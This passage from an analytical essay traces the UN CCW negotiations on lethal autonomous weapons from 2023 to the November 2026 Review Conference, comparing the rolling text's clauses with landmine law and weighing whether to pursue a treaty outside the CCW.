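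A chair's summary of the talks was more explicit about individuals. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, the summary listed as a possible basis for consensus that operators and commanders must apply the law of war through the chain of command.

### The rival drafts of 2023

In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft articles that mostly restated existing law. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and weapons designed to attack civilians. They would also prohibit designing a weapon to carry out attacks for which the command using it would not be responsible. To reduce the risk to civilians, the seven countries suggested limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation, as well as the three self-disabling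 mechanisms from mine law.

The clause on the command's responsibility would forbid a weapon whose attacks nobody has to answer for, which seems to address Sparrow's concern. Its sponsors generally hold that the command is responsible for whatever it deploys, so it is hard to think of a weapon they would admit the clause covers. In 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, Brazil, Chile and Mexico had proposed prohibiting weapons that do not allow anyone to attribute responsibility. That test would ban more weapons if it depended on what investigators could establish after a strike rather than on who was formally in command.

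A group of mostly Latin American states submitted a rival draft in 2023 for a binding Protocol VI that would require meaningful human control. The following year, some delegations asked for a moratorium on the weapons until states agreed on a treaty, according to a United Nations record. Others replied that existing law was enough.

### The rolling text beside the mine rules

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE on LAWS from 2024 to 2026, combined states' proposals in a rolling text, which the group revised repeatedly. The table compares the version of 18 December 2025 with the mine rules. "Protocol" means Amended Protocol II.

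| Rolling text, December 2025 | Nearest mine rule | How close |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering | Protocol, Article 3(3) | Nearly the same wording |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Protocol, Article 3(8), on indiscriminate placement | Similar aim |
| States may keep unlawful weapons only for training and countermeasures, in minimum numbers | Mine Ban Treaty, Article 3 | Same structure |
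| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Protocol's 30-day and 120-day limits on some mines | Similar aim, but no figures |
| Operation within a defined perimeter | Protocol, Article 5 | Similar aim, but no fence or guards |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Protocol, Articles 5 and 6 | Same terms, but no reliability standard |
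| States, parties and individuals are responsible for their decisions | Protocol, Article 3(2) | Broader, but no duty to clear |
| States must prevent and suppress violations | Protocol, Article 14(1) | Nearly the same wording |
| Instructions and training | Protocol, Article 14(3) | Similar |
| Legal review | None | Comes from Additional Protocol I |

The clause on violations is the best evidence of borrowing. In both texts, states must take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under" their jurisdiction. The match is too long to be a coincidence, though the drafters could have taken the wording from similar clauses in the Mine Ban Treaty or the cluster munitions convention. The drafters also used other CCW protocols. For instance, their ban on attacking civilians follows the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons more closely than the one on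 mines.

The rolling text copies Article 14 of Amended Protocol II but leaves out its requirement for penal sanctions against people who wilfully harm civilians. It instead requires states to "ensure individual accountability". That wording could cover careless commanders as well as wilful ones, but a state could argue that a reprimand was enough.

The self-disabling mechanisms probably reached the rolling text through the allied draft articles, which listed the same three mechanisms. If so, this part of mine law entered the talks mainly through governments that did not want a ban. A weapon could comply without any of the mechanisms, as long as someone could deactivate it in time.

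The limits are also weaker than the mine rules they are modelled on. The protocol's fencing rule is mandatory, whereas the rolling text says only that governments "should" limit an autonomous weapon's targets, duration and area. It sets no maximum duration, so the commander on the farmer's road could set a limit of thirty days or three hundred, as long as the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. That condition is close to the ICRC's test and requires more of a commander than setting a timer does.

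Some clauses go beyond anything in mine law. A weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. This would rule out much of what worried Sparrow. States must also have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. After a death like the farmer's, this clause might matter most to the family, although the investigators would belong to the army that deployed the weapon.

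The text also calls for understandable controls and for training in what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures and argued that responsibility is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon.

Most of the omissions concern what happens after someone activates the weapon. The rolling text includes no duty to record where a weapon was used, warn civilians, clear what remains or help the injured. Leaving out clearance is understandable if delegates expected armies to recover or disable their weapons, though some munitions will fail. The lack of a duty to keep records is harder to defend, since an autonomous weapon could log its position automatically.

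### What the group adopted in September 2026

UNODA lists another rolling text from June 2026, draft reports from July and early September, and the final report. The group officially adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September, but delegates had agreed to stop the clock that evening and finished in the early hours of 5 September.

The final report repeats that responsibility cannot pass to machines and keeps the responsible chain of command and the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the official documents. States should, as far as feasible, be able to stop or neutralise a weapon. The group's definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

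That exclusion resembles the line in mine law between victim-activated and command-detonated munitions, though nothing shows that the drafters took it from there. The exclusion also covers a specific group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained before the adoption that this means a group the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system finds the members, the weapon still counts as autonomous. An order to strike the five troop carriers that a scout is watching might therefore fall outside the definition if the commander also chose the moment, while an order to strike any troop carrier on the farmer's road for thirty days would fall within it.

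Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts to the draft text. The group removed references to design and development, which makes it easier to overlook the designer of the road weapons. It also deleted ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of war. Traceability was the part of the drafts closest to the mine protocol's duty to keep records. Without it, an army could still say that humans are responsible while using a weapon that leaves no evidence of what anyone decided.

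The group had removed the restriction to military objectives by nature before the July draft. The ICRC tried to restore it in August in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also proposed prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Those words come almost directly from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC was in effect asking states to repeat the choice they had made in 1997, but neither proposal succeeded.

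States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the passages using "must" only reflect obligations each state already has. It also said that the human control requirement does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has approved beforehand. On that reading, the commander's order on day one could be all the human control the text requires. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained at a preparatory meeting days later that a few delegations had forced through "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. But it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty.

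### The votes and the mandate of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the Review Conference. In September 2025, 42 states jointly said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. The campaign's later figure of 98 may not be comparable, because Jurist says it covers states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

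On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so a government could vote for it and still prefer guidelines.

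Proposals for the next mandate differed widely. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise that most states initially backed. The table is based on figures from 日本時事新聞 and Løvold.

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
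| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States said nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits. It also argued that states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. These advantages are real, but a government could ignore a voluntary limit on duration as soon as it became inconvenient, and the family of someone killed could not claim that the state had broken it.

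The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Løvold describes how the wording weakened during the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up "protocol" in favour of an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still required states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Much of this happened in private, and the final document does not identify the states that objected, so the details come from journalists and delegates.

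Under the adopted decision, the expert group must draw up the instrument by consensus. The instrument will set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. The group must also consider whether that law needs further development and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The previous mandate was only to formulate elements. The conference also endorsed the September elements. Because the group works by consensus, any one state can still block the recommendation in 2028.

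Accounts of the outcome differ mainly in what they compare it with. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward", as quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That description is defensible after more than ten years of talks without a drafting mandate. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty, which most states that took a position had wanted.

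### Leaving the CCW again

States that wanted a mine ban were also disappointed by a consensus result in 1996, and turned to the Ottawa process. The 1996 conference had at least produced a binding protocol, while the 2026 conference produced no new rules, so dissatisfied states now have a stronger reason to leave. But the drafting mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to stay until 2028.

Campaigners have proposed for years that the talks leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2021 Human Rights Watch suggested a stand-alone process or the UN General Assembly if the CCW failed to agree on a mandate. Article 36 (2024) also suggested the General Assembly, and wanted a forum "where progress cannot be blocked". After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to look elsewhere.

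Governments have been more cautious. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, but it was also one of the seven states proposing a protocol there. At the September meeting, Russia called discussions in other forums "counterproductive", while the United Kingdom described the CCW as "uniquely suited" to the subject. Türkiye also prefers the CCW and opposes a binding treaty. Japan argued in 2024 that rules can be effective only if states with advanced technology take part.

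Japan's argument is the most serious objection to a separate treaty. If Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stayed out, the treaty would restrict Japan's forces but not those of its neighbours or its main ally. A CCW protocol would have the same problem, because it binds only the states that accept it. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. Staying in the CCW therefore gives supporters of a treaty a chance to influence these powers, but does not ensure that those powers will accept the result.

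A separate process could restore what the September text lost, including traceability and the ban on targeting people, and could add the records and penal sanctions required by mine law. Supporters could adopt the resulting treaty by majority vote, as the mine ban's supporters were prepared to do at Oslo in 1997. But the 163 governments that voted in favor in October were voting for negotiations within the CCW, and some of them might not join a separate process.

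No government appears to have taken on the role Canada played in 1996. The expert group on autonomous weapons next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027, when supporters of a treaty will see whether Russia and the United States are willing to discuss prohibitions.
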